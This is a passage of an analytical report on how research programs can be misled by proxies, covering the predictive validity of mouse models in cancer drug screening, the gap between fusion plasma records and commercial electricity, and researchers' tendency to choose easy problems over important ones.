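Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, asked why the drug industry had become less productive even as its tools improved. Through the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and testing them became far cheaper. Yet from 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years. They suspected that the tests had become faster but less predictive.

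A simplified version of their model shows why that would matter so much. Give every candidate drug two numbers: its score in mice and its true effect in patients. Measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate, and suppose that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, which is the predictive validity of the mouse test. A candidate that scores *y* in mice then has an expected true effect of *r* × *y*. If a program tests *N* candidates and picks the one with the highest score,

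expected true effect of the winner = *r* × (expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws).

The highest of 100 draws averages about 2.51, so with *r* = 0.5 the winner's expected true effect is 0.5 × 2.51, or about 1.25. With *r* = 0.4, the program needs roughly 700 candidates to do equally well, because the expected maximum has to be about 3.13.

| Correlation with effect in patients | Expected true effect, best of 100 | Candidates needed to reach 1.25 |
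|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | about 700 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | about 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | about 3 billion |

The first drop of 0.1 in correlation multiplies the number of candidates that must be tested by seven, and the next multiplies it by nearly sixty. After that, no screening program could test enough candidates to compensate. Scannell and Bosley instead measured the share of selected candidates that turn out to work, and found that across much of the range they modeled, a change of 0.1 in correlation mattered more than a tenfold change in the number tested. They also tried other distributions, often with similar results.

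Their measure also helps in interpreting the dismal trial figures. Suppose one candidate in a hundred would work, and a program sends the top hundredth by mouse score into trials. With a correlation of 0.5, only about 13 percent of those drugs would succeed. With 0.3, between 5 and 6 percent would, which is close to the actual success rate in cancer trials. Nobody knows the true share of good candidates, so this calculation does not estimate the validity of mouse models, but it shows that a test can be much better than random selection even when about 90 percent of the drugs it picks fail.

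Sloppy experiments also lower the correlation. A test's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that is not noise, and random error multiplies the correlation by the square root of that share. If 36 percent of the variation is noise, a model with a correlation of 0.5 performs like one with 0.4, and the program needs seven times as many candidates. Larger groups of mice reduce this error, but even careful experiments won't help if the mouse is biologically the wrong model.

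Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the decline occurs because good models fall out of use. A model that predicts well leads to good drugs, and companies and scientists then become less interested in the disease. Research concentrates on the remaining diseases, whose models have led to few good drugs. This hypothesis is hard to test because drug developers never measure most of the correlations involved.

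### The case for the mouse

Immunotherapy is the best evidence against the critics. In 1996 Dana Leach, Matthew Krummel and James Allison reported that an antibody against CTLA-4, a molecule that restrains the immune system's T cells, made mice reject tumors, including some that were already growing. A human version of the antibody, ipilimumab, won FDA approval for advanced melanoma in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. Such drugs, called checkpoint inhibitors, account for much of the improved survival in metastatic melanoma described in the previous section.

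Those mice had working immune systems and carried mouse tumors. The xenograft mice that Weinberg complained about lack the T cells on which the treatment depends, so a program that relied on them alone would have rejected the idea. One success is weak evidence about the average mouse experiment, but it shows that "mouse models" are several proxies that miss different things, and that a program can do serious damage by choosing the wrong one for its question.

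Some of the failures come from how people use the animals. Brennan and colleagues write that the vast majority of rodent studies of childhood cancer used doses and schedules unlike those patients receive. For the drug carboplatin, the usual conversion by body size turns a typical child's dose into 187 milligrams per kilogram for a mouse, which is more than mice can tolerate. Matching the amount of drug in the blood gives a dose of 80 milligrams per kilogram. Conversely, giving mice more of a drug than a patient could survive would make the drug look better than it is.

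The lack of a replacement was a fair defense of mouse models in 2004, and is still partly one. *Flasks, fibres and flanks* (Newell, 2001), a commentary on the NCI comparison, agreed that mice could not replace a phase II trial, but argued that doctors, regulators, ethics committees and patients all need some reason to expect a benefit before anyone takes a new drug. *Building a healthy mouse model ecosystem to interrogate cancer biology* (Devlin and Roberts, 2022) recommends using several models with different weaknesses instead of looking for the single best one. In their example, early safety studies of benzene used mice that happen to resist it, and predicted that people could safely tolerate high exposures. Later work with genetically varied mice came closer to the human response.

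The added models do have to differ from the existing ones. Scannell and Bosley found that a second test can make decisions worse if its results correlate closely with those of the first test but poorly with results in patients.

### The move away from animal tests

Since 2022 the United States has been reducing its reliance on animal studies. A law signed that December lets companies support an application for human trials with other methods, such as cell tests or computer models. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to phase out animal tests, starting with those for monoclonal antibodies, and to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years. The same month, NIH announced that it would reduce animal use in the research it funds and set up an office to develop and validate alternatives. In December 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that would let the makers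 of many antibodies shorten or skip long toxicity studies in monkeys.

None of this bans mouse experiments, and the FDA's part mostly concerns whether a drug is safe, not whether it shrinks tumors. The case for change on safety is good. In *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities*, Atkins, George and colleagues compared animal and patient results for 108 cancer drugs and found that the animal results predicted toxicity in patients poorly. The policy does weaken the second of Weinberg's two reasons, regulatory inertia, but a chip lined with human cells is also a proxy, and someone has to test how well it predicts what happens in patients.

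These federal plans are easy to confuse with the "gold standard science" guidelines that NIH adopted in August 2025. *Publishing gold standard science* (McNally, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes those guidelines, which aim to make research more transparent and reliable. They relate to the problems that Begley and Ellis found, not to the choice between mice and alternatives.

### Validating and retiring a proxy

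A proxy has to be validated against the real goal, or against something much closer to the goal than the proxy is. The NCI's screens show how easily a program can end up checking one proxy against another. By the late 1990s, the NCI tested compounds first on 60 lines of human cancer cells in dishes, then on cells inside tiny fibers implanted in mice, then on xenografts. Johnson and colleagues showed that strong results in the dishes predicted results in the fibers, which in turn predicted results in xenografts. Only the last link, from xenografts to patients, bore on the mission, and it was weak. Even the patient results were measured by tumor shrinkage, which Leaf's sources considered a bad guide to survival.

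A funder that wants to know how well a mouse model predicts results in people should record the model's score for every candidate drug, including the low scorers, before the trial results are known. Some low scorers also need to be tested in people, because otherwise the funder can't compare their results with those of the high scorers. Giving people a drug that failed in mice is hard to justify, but researchers can run the model on drugs that reached trials for other reasons and on drugs that have already failed in people.

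Measuring a model's validity also takes more cases than anyone usually has. With 39 drugs, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7. Narrowing that to within 0.1 either way would take roughly 220 drugs. So a difference in validity that changes the size of the search sevenfold can't be detected in the NCI's data, and a single company is unlikely to do better unless it pools results with its competitors. As *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* points out, there is little to validate a model against where few treatments work. Relying on the few known drugs may also favor models that miss new kinds of treatment. The same problem is worse for tests of AI systems more capable than any yet built.

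Retiring a proxy is easier if the funder decides beforehand what would count against it, for example a correlation below 0.3 after a stated number of trials, and gives the decision to people whose careers do not depend on the model. Researchers should run the old and new tests side by side on the same drugs for a while, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the replacement is better.

The NCI has shown that a funder can retire a proxy. It replaced its main rodent screen in 1975 and again around 1990. According to Abdolahi and colleagues, it dropped the 60 cell lines in 2016 in favor of xenografts taken directly from patients, and set out to store at least 1,000 of them. In one series that Johnson and colleagues cite, such xenografts matched the patient's response in 19 of 21 tumors that responded to treatment and 57 of 59 that did not. But the treatments were standard drugs already known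 to work in some patients, and Johnson and colleagues were unsure how far the result would carry over to new drugs, which are the ones a screening program has to choose among.

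## Measuring the distance left: fusion energy

Fusion researchers have a much better measure of their progress than cancer researchers, who have never had enough data to say how well their mice predict results in patients. In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson worked out how hot and dense fusion fuel must be, and how well it must hold its heat, to release more energy than people put into it. Scientists have compared their experiments with Lawson's conditions ever since, and by that measure they have made enormous progress. But *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, no experiment had produced more electricity than its facility used.

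### Density, temperature and time

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei fuse into a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse in useful numbers only at around a hundred million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. Some machines hold the plasma with magnets, most often in a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it flies apart.

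The neutrons escape, and a power station would have to catch them and use their heat. The helium nuclei can stay and keep the fuel hot. At a steady temperature, the heat that each cubic meter of plasma gains equals the heat it loses:

outside heating + helium heating = radiation + 3*nT*/*τ*

Here *n* is the density, *T* is the temperature, and *τ* is the energy confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would take to leak its heat if all heating stopped. Two nuclei have to meet for fusion to happen, so helium heating grows with the square of the density, as radiation does. The leak grows only in proportion to density. Doubling the density therefore makes up for halving the confinement time, and at a given temperature only the product *n* × *τ* matters. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, give the value that a plasma needs to reach a gain of *Q*,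 the ratio of fusion power to the outside heating that the fuel absorbs:

*nτ* = 3*T* ÷ [(0.2 + 1/*Q*) × *F* − *B*]

*F* is the fusion power and *B* the radiated power, each divided by *n*² so that it depends only on temperature. The 0.2 is the helium's share of the fusion energy. The Lawson criterion usually refers to ignition, the point at which helium heating covers all the losses. The plasma then needs no outside heating, so *Q* is infinite and 1/*Q* is zero. Below about 50 million degrees, radiation removes more heat than the helium supplies, so ignition is impossible at any density or confinement time.

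Multiplying *nτ* by the temperature gives the triple product, *nTτ*. An ideal plasma needs a triple product of at least 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³ for its fusion power to equal the heating power it absorbs, and at least 2.9 × 10²¹ to ignite. People can use this number to compare very different machines and plot seventy years of progress on one chart.

The triple product can still mislead. A designer can trade density for confinement time, but cannot trade either for temperature. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) describes an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that passed 10²¹, more than twice the minimum for breakeven, but its fuel was at only about 30 million degrees, much too cold for breakeven. Among tokamaks, the American TFTR holds the record for the triple product, but the European JET holds the record for gain. Advocates of a design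 also sometimes inflate its triple product by using the length of the pulse in place of the confinement time.

These errors are much easier to correct than those in mouse studies, because anyone who knows the temperature and the actual confinement time can do it. The harder problem is that Lawson's conditions describe the fuel, while the mission is to sell electricity.

### From scientific gain to affordable electricity

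Wurzel and Hsu distinguish several kinds of gain. Scientific gain is the fusion energy divided by the energy that reaches the plasma chamber or the laser target. Wall-plug gain divides the same fusion energy by the electricity that the machine draws. Engineering gain is the electricity a plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it uses to run itself:

engineering gain = *e* × *h* × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

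In this formula *h* is the share of the input electricity that arrives as heating, and *e* is the share of the plant's heat that its turbines turn into electricity, about 0.4. For magnetic machines *h* is around 0.7, so a plant would start to export power at a scientific gain of about 2.6. For lasers *h* is only around 0.1, so a plant would need a gain of about 24. A practical power station needs a higher gain, which Wurzel and Hsu put at roughly 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for lasers. At those gains, a plant would export about three units of electricity for each one it used.

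A plant with that engineering gain could still fail commercially if neutrons wear out its walls, repairs keep it shut for half the year, or its power costs more than anyone will pay. Wurzel and Hsu treat economics and social acceptance as separate from energy gain and equally important. They observe that most private fusion companies have chosen designs that score lower on Lawson's conditions because they expect those designs to be cheaper or easier for the public to accept. These companies have accepted a worse score on the proxy for a reason tied to the mission.

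### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, aims 192 laser beams at a small cylinder, which gives off X-rays that crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of fuel. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) reports that on December 5, 2022, a shot released 3.15 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser light. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than it took to set off. The latest record, set on April 7, 2025, is 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

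| Fusion energy divided by | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reaching the capsule (about 0.25 MJ in 2022) | more than 10 | not available |
| Laser light (scientific gain) | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Electricity from the grid (about 300 MJ) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The 2025 figure in the last row assumes that the laser drew as much electricity as in 2022. All of these ratios are correct, so a press office could truthfully describe the 2022 shot as either a tenfold gain or a 99 percent loss. Even with a steam turbine, the facility could have recovered less than 1 percent of the electricity it used.

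Scientific gain rose 2.7-fold between the two shots. Raising laser efficiency from NIF's 0.7 percent to the 10 percent that Wurzel and Hsu assume for a power plant would have increased wall-plug gain about fifteenfold without any improvement in scientific gain. A plant would also have to fire several times a second, because one record shot a day averages only about 100 watts of heat.

NIF's main mission is to help maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions, not to produce electricity, so none of this is a failure on its part. A speaker at the 2022 announcement said the laser "wasn't designed to be efficient" (transcript by Rev, 2022). According to AIP's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (2022), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons program, was then spending $580 million a year on this kind of fusion. The Department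 of Energy had requested $3 million to study it as an energy source.

The weapons work has continued since. Brunton (2026) reports in *National Ignition Facility Update* that a recent ignition shot supported the certification of the W87-1 warhead. Damage to the optics has temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 MJ, but an upgrade due in 2032 should raise the laser's energy to 2.6 MJ and the yield above 30 MJ. NNSA (2026) justifies the upgrade entirely by the needs of the stockpile. The upgrade would bring scientific gain to about 12, still far short of the 100 that a laser power plant needs.

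Keeping Livermore open may have been one motive for building NIF. Victor Reis, a former Energy Department official who helped create the program behind it, told Physics Today that after the Cold War people were saying the country did not need Livermore, and that NIF was the big project that would keep the laboratory going. The laboratory clearly had its own reasons for wanting NIF, though NIF has also turned out to be useful for the weapons mission.

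### The American energy program, 1976 to 1996

The government's program to produce electricity from fusion relied mainly on magnets. The Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (July 1976) set the goal of developing and demonstrating commercial power stations. The planners knew that others would decide the budget, so they described five levels of effort, which they called Logics.

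| Scenario | Demonstration plant operating | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I: research at an arbitrary level | perhaps never | not estimated |
| Logic II: moderate growth | 2005 | 16.2 |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Logic IV: accelerated | early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| Logic V: maximum effective effort | around 1990 | 20.1 |

Going slowly would not have saved money. Logic II cost more than Logic IV because it paid for laboratories and staff over more years.

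The GAO (1979), Congress's auditor, found that nobody knew whether fusion would ever be commercially viable, and advised Congress not to count on it for near-term or mid-term energy needs. Congress was more hopeful, and in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 it set a target of a working demonstration plant by the end of the century. Meeting that target required later Congresses to supply the money each year, and they did not do so once oil became cheap again.

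One casualty was the magnetic mirror, the main alternative to the tokamak. A mirror is a straight tube with stronger magnetic fields at its ends, which turn the plasma back. The 1976 plan scheduled an assessment of mirrors for 1982 and a possible mirror power plant for 2004. In February 1986, Livermore finished a mirror machine that cost about $372 million, and the Department of Energy mothballed it before it ran any experiments.

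The tone of the official plans had changed by then. Department of Energy (1985) described fusion as "a future energy option" and stressed its contributions to basic plasma physics. AIP reports that the fusion budget then fell much more sharply than before, from $357.2 million in 1995 to $244.1 million in 1996. Logic II, the slowest scenario with a date, had called for $600 million in 1995 at 1978 prices. Consumer prices had more than doubled since 1978, so in real terms the 1995 budget was about a quarter of that amount, and the 1996 budget was less than a fifth of what Logic II required.

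Congress told the Department of Energy to restructure the program around the smaller budget. The Fusion Energy Advisory Committee (1996) voted unanimously for a new mission and by 10 to 2 for the detailed recommendations. That mission was to advance plasma science, fusion science and fusion technology, which the committee called "the knowledge base needed for an economically and environmentally attractive fusion energy source." Its report, as AIP quotes it, proposed turning "away from the expensive development path" toward cheaper basic science. Fusion Energy Base's *Recalling a prediction of the 1996 US fusion restructuring plan* attributes the change to the drive in Congress to balance the budget and a realization that tokamaks built with the technology of the time would cost too much.

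According to AIP, the committee also called this "a time of tremendous progress and opportunity in fusion." It was right by physical measures. TFTR and JET set their records between 1996 and 1997, just as the United States stopped trying to build a power plant.

### ITER and the return to an energy goal

The restructured program relied on international work for large experiments, above all on ITER, a giant tokamak under construction in southern France. Its designers aim for a gain of 10. ITER will have no turbines to generate electricity, so even if it succeeds completely, the last steps toward fusion electricity would require another machine.

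ITER has run very late. In 2024 the ITER Organization announced that research operation would begin in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. The previous schedule had set first plasma for 2025 and deuterium-tritium operation for 2035. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that European auditors put the cost of Europe's share at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion. Construction has gone better recently. By July 2026 workers had installed six of the nine sections of the reactor's core, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The sixth was installed almost six months ahead of the revised schedule, but because ITER had reset its own dates, it could be ahead of schedule and still years late.

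American policy has returned to energy. The Energy Act of 2020 made a pilot plant a national goal, and in 2022 the Biden administration announced a "bold decadal vision" for commercial fusion, with a pilot plant in the 2030s. Private investors put a record $3.8 billion into fusion companies in the first eight months of 2026, after $3.3 billion in all of 2025. Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research site in New Mexico in August and signed a cooperation agreement with NNSA. ABC7 San Francisco's *World's 1st fusion factory in Livermore aims to be clean energy source* (2026) reports that another company, Inertia, is trying to turn Livermore's laser results into a commercial plant. These sums are large for private science but far below the nearly $80 billion that Logic III would cost at today's prices.

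### Too little money or the wrong work

Supporters of fusion often argue that the American program never failed, because nobody paid for it. Their best evidence is the 1976 plan, which said that under Logic I a practical fusion system "might never be built." The country then spent far less than Logic II required and built no plant. The abandoned mirror machine also fits this account better than it fits mission drift, since physicists who cared only about plasma would have badly wanted to run it.

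However, the plan shows only what fusion officials expected the money to achieve. They wrote it with advice from the laboratories that would receive the funds, and its dates depended on the physics going well. Later funded projects suggest the estimates were optimistic. NIF cost about $3.5 billion instead of $1 billion and reached ignition ten years after its target date. The same proportional overrun would have raised the cost of Logic III to more than $50 billion in 1978 dollars. The Department of Energy's *Strategic plan for the restructured US fusion energy sciences program* noted that Europe and Japan were continuing with goal-oriented programs, but neither has a fusion power plant today.

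The other explanation is that the program drifted toward plasma science. The 1976 planners listed 21 things a demonstration plant would need. Four concerned plasma physics, and the other 17 included wall materials, tritium supply, maintenance and economics. Yet Wurzel and Hsu write that plasma physics "has dominated fusion-energy research to this day." The United States never built the engineering and materials test reactor, which the planners considered the most expensive supporting facility. The 1985 plan suggests that the emphasis was changing a decade before Congress forced the change.

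Some of that emphasis was sensible, because the walls and turbines are useless without a plasma that stays hot. In 1996, Congress cut the money first, and the department then announced a new mission and gave its reasons, so this was not a case of scientists quietly following their interests. By the definitions in this report's first section, the change looks more like a justified reorientation than drift, whether or not the decision was a good one.

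Lack of money is probably the better explanation for the missed dates, although nobody can know whether Logic III would have worked. But lack of money does not explain why so much of the remaining budget went to physics. Physics was cheaper than engineering, physicists were giving the advice, and advances in physics raised the triple product, the best-known measure of progress. As it rose, the program seemed to be getting closer to a power plant, even when nobody was working on most of the plant.

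### Choosing a measure that includes the whole mission

One way to test a measure is to imagine a program that meets it and ask whether the mission could still fail. A machine could set a record for the triple product and still be too cold to break even. Another could reach a scientific gain of 100 with a laser that fires once a day. A third could export electricity for an hour, then need a year of repairs. A fusion measure that passes this test would be something like the electricity a plant sells over several years, minus all the electricity it uses, at a price that covers its full cost without special subsidies. The plant should also have to produce its own tritium, because otherwise it could run for a while on fuel that later plants would be unable to buy.

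That measure, however, would have stood at zero since 1955, and managers could not have used it to choose between two experiments. Managers also need intermediate measures, and the 1976 planners had a good method for finding them. The planners started from the finished plant, listed its 21 requirements, and defined four levels of test for each, from early trials to a full-scale prototype. A funder with such a list could judge the program by its least advanced requirement instead of its most impressive result. For example, a new plasma record would count for little until someone had also tested the reactor walls.

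Researchers also need to stop using an intermediate measure once it no longer tracks progress. Wurzel and Hsu stopped plotting NIF's triple product after a shot in August 2021 that crossed one threshold for ignition. Beyond that threshold, a better shot can have a lower triple product, because the fuel burns harder and blows itself apart sooner. They now track NIF by scientific gain, and suggest wall-plug gain for machines that perform even better.

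The European Commission's new fusion strategy would fail the test. Feore reports that the Commission aims to have the regulations, industry and finance for commercial plants in place by 2034 but has set no date for generating electricity, so it could meet its deadline even if nobody knew how to build a working plant.

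## Choosing problems by importance rather than ease

In 1976, fusion planners listed 21 things a power plant would need, but plasma physics still dominated the research that followed. Researchers choose problems partly by what they can finish, and over thousands of grants those choices can shift a program toward the easiest problems, even when it has a good list of requirements.

When researchers choose problems by ease rather than importance, the result may be tractability substitution or the streetlight effect. The streetlight effect is named after a joke about a drunk who looks for his lost wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there, even though he dropped it somewhere else. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the story to behavioral science in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964) and called it the principle of the drunkard's search. Later writers use "streetlight effect"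 more loosely. The New Republic defines it as "the tendency of researchers to study what is easy to study," and critics now make that charge against many fields, including AI alignment research. *Streetlight Effects* (Khurana, 2023) treats it as a psychological bias, but economists have shown that unbiased people can also end up searching where it is easiest.

### Why the easier problem wins

Funders judge a project before anyone has done it, so they tend to favor projects that look likely to succeed. *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) describes work on this tendency by the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the statistician Kevin Gross. Bergstrom often cites a European program for high-risk research whose managers boasted that 80 percent of its projects had produced major advances, a rate that suggests the projects weren't very risky. Scientists also push one another toward safe projects, because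 even a forgiving colleague prefers a finished paper to a story about a risk that failed.

The length of a grant probably matters too. *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of research on NIH funding, describes a comparison of NIH grantees with similar scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The institute is a private charity that funds people instead of projects and gives them longer before renewal. Its scientists wrote more novel and more highly cited papers, but also more flops. They received detailed feedback and had less paperwork too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra time contributed. A 2025 study found that NIH penalizes risky research at renewal, especially when the investigator is new. Sampat still finds "no smoking gun" showing that NIH reviewers discriminate against innovative work, partly because most outside researchers cannot see the rejected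 applications.

### The neglect of metastasis

Metastasis causes about 90 percent of cancer deaths. Yet *Fortune* examined NCI grants back to 1972 for Leaf's article and found that less than 0.5 percent of proposals focused primarily on metastasis. Of the nearly 8,900 proposals the NCI funded in 2003, 92 percent did not contain the word "metastasis." One researcher who wanted to compare gene regulation in metastases and in primary tumors was resubmitting a proposal for the third time.

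Isaiah Fidler, a cancer biologist in Houston, explained the neglect of metastasis by saying that "it's tough" and that nobody rewards people for doing tough things. In his view, reviewers are more comfortable with a plan built around a single antibody. The spread of cancer may involve dozens of processes throughout the body, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Drug companies also stayed away because regulators want to see that a drug has an effect, and a shrinking tumor is much easier to see than a metastasis that never appears.

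These counts are rough, because a study of how cells invade nearby tissue may bear on metastasis without using the word, and someone had to judge which proposals focused on it "primarily." Metastasis's share of funding also need not match its 90 percent share of deaths, since preventing a tumor also prevents its metastases. But half a percent is so low that an institute that chose it deliberately should have been able to explain why.

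### Genes that people already study

Genetics offers better evidence, because researchers can count the papers on each of the roughly 19,000 human genes that code for proteins. According to BioWorld, the Toronto biologist Aled Edwards and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2011 that more than 75 percent of research on human proteins still concerned the 10 percent known before scientists mapped the genome. They blamed cautious funders and reviewers, and a lack of tools such as antibodies. Edwards told The Scientist that the argument over tools is circular, because people justify a project by the importance of its protein, which is hard to show without tools.

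Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) examined whether neglected genes are less important. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, they collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features for each of 12,948 genes and trained a model to predict how many papers each gene had. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual counts. A model using only 15 of the features, including the length of the gene and how much of its protein certain cells make, did nearly as well. Scientists had already suspected that all 15 affected how easily a gene could be studied with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on the matching genes in mice, flies and other laboratory organisms raised the correlation to 0.87.

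The most-studied genes deserved some of their extra attention, since they were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as links to human traits in genome-wide surveys. But they received about 13 times as much attention. Genes reported by 1991 made up 16 percent of all genes but accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015. Difficulty no longer explains much of this imbalance. Twenty-seven percent of the genes had never been examined in a full paper, yet data suggesting possible experiments were already available for 83 percent of those.

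Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the point at which scientists drop understudied genes. In one set of 148 studies that measured the activity of many genes at once, 18,295 genes showed a significant change in at least one experiment. The titles and abstracts named 161 of them. An abstract only has room for a few genes, so the small number proves little, but those 161 were far better studied than the rest. Modern equipment had given scientists data on nearly every gene, but they wrote mostly about the ones they already knew.

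Fear of obscurity doesn't seem to justify avoiding less-studied genes, since papers on them have tended to collect more citations since 2001. But citation counts leave out projects that never produced a paper, and a junior scientist who picks an unknown gene has good reason to worry about that outcome.

### How a promising result can narrow the search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) explains how rational people with accurate data can search too narrowly. In its model, researchers choose among projects of unknown value in two rounds. Everyone sees the first-round results before choosing again, and any number of researchers can work on the same project without reducing its value to each of them. In a numerical example with five researchers and five projects, each project has a 70 percent chance of being worth nothing, a 10 percent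 chance of being worth 6, and a 20 percent chance of being worth 15.

Suppose five researchers all learn at the start that one project is worth 6. An unknown project is worth 3.6 on average, so a researcher who tries one gives up 2.4 in the first round. The researcher also has a 20 percent chance of finding a project worth 9 more than the known one and working on it in the second round, which adds 1.8 on average. Because 1.8 is less than 2.4, nobody explores, and each researcher earns 12 over the two rounds. The group would do better if one researcher explored, because all five would learn about any better project, and their combined gain in the second round would average five times 1.8, or 9.

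With no information, the five would have spread out across the projects. They would have found one worth 15 about 67 percent of the time and earned 14.6 each on average. Even if they had learned that one project was worthless, they would have earned 13.5, more than they earned after the promising news.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this on 180 participants, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden in five mountains. Revealing a medium-value gem reduced the share of unknown mountains that groups explored by 38.6 percentage points and made them 56 percent less likely to find the most valuable gem, but it reduced their earnings by only about 5 percent. People who settle for a moderate success would hardly notice this loss, but it would be large for a program whose mission depends on finding the best option.

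Two inherited diseases show a similar pattern. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Much of the later work followed that lead, and nobody identified the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, found only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and identified the cause by 1991, with about as many publications as for Tangier disease.

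Across thousands of diseases, those with a promising but second-rate gene by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterward than those with only weak leads. The delay averaged 2.8 years. The two groups of diseases may have differed in other ways, so Hoelzemann and colleagues also used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice share it. This makes it partly luck which diseases got a promising lead first, and the result held. One weakness is that their score for a gene's value depends partly on how many sources support it, so it measures attention as well as importance.

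### When the easy problem is the right one

In the same model, everyone does better by sticking with the known project, worth 6, when more valuable projects are rare enough. If only 5 percent of the projects were worth 15, a researcher who tried an unknown one would lose 4.65 and the whole group would gain just 2.25.

Money spent on an important problem is mostly wasted if no one has a workable way to approach it. Sampat notes that both economists and NIH leaders want funding to follow scientific opportunity as well as the burden of disease. But the best judges of opportunity usually already work on the favored problems. A funder can at least ask them to write down how the easier problem leads to the harder one, and when someone will move on to the harder one.

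### What it costs to move scientists

Even a funder who has found a neglected problem may struggle to get anyone to work on it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied NIH requests for applications, in which the agency names a topic and invites proposals. Scientists responded to the money, but far more to how closely the topic matched their earlier work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

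According to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, given in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference," took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no dollar figure, but it adds that the cost may be worth paying because more productive scientists pursue these grants. Sampat points out that this productivity advantage disappears after controlling for differences between scientists and fields, so the requests probably attracted productive people without making anyone more productive.

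Scientists are right to hesitate before changing fields. Musser reports on a 2025 study of 26 million papers, in which just over 7 percent of papers by scientists in their home discipline were among the 5 percent most cited, compared with 2 percent of papers by newcomers. The study attributes the gap mainly to the difficulty of learning a new field, and finds that it has grown over the decades. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a similar penalty in admissions to doctoral programs. Students who changed fields and got in were also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to do exceptional work. But a recommendation from someone who had published in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. This result is only suggestive, but it supports pairing newcomers with people who already know the problem, which costs much less than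 a million dollars a year.

### Whether AI tools widen the choice

The largest study so far, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), found that in every field, AI-assisted research covered a narrower range of topics and led to more overlapping work, even though AI makes unfamiliar methods and data easier to use. The study, which *Nature* published in January 2026, covers 41 million papers by Musser's count. Scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who did not, and they advanced faster.

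The study cannot fully establish that AI caused the narrowing, because topics with plenty of data suit AI tools and may already have been crowded. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reviews a wider set of studies and finds that AI can enhance and constrain scientific creativity. We can learn little from these studies about newer AI agents that can carry out long projects. If these agents can take up an unfamiliar topic more cheaply than a scientist can, much of the cost that Myers measured could disappear, but someone would still have to give them the neglected topic.

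### Mapping a portfolio onto its bottlenecks

A funder can look for neglected problems by working backward from the mission to list the bottlenecks, as the fusion planners did, and then mapping current spending onto that list. NIH had no official mapping of its grants to diseases until 2008. Sampat and colleagues then found that its spending tracked deaths and hospital stays fairly well. But an agency can spend the right amount on a disease and still put nearly all of it into the easy part, so a funder needs to sort grants by bottleneck. Keyword searches do this poorly, especially once applicants learn which words to include. It would be better for two people with no stake in the grants to read each one and name the bottleneck its success would remove, or answer "none" if it wouldn't remove any.

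Then someone has to identify what result would remove each bottleneck. For metastasis, it might be a blood test showing that cancer cells have begun to spread, which would let companies test drugs against that spread without waiting years to see whether patients die. Leaf thought such markers probably existed, though nobody knew what they were.

Suppose a foundation spends $100 million a year to reduce deaths from one common cancer. All figures are invented, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

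| Bottleneck | Spending now ($ million) | Deaths averted a year if solved | Chance that another $10 million a year solves it within five years | Expected deaths averted a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary tumors resist drugs | 70 | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Doctors find tumors too late | 15 | 6,000 | 2% | 120 |
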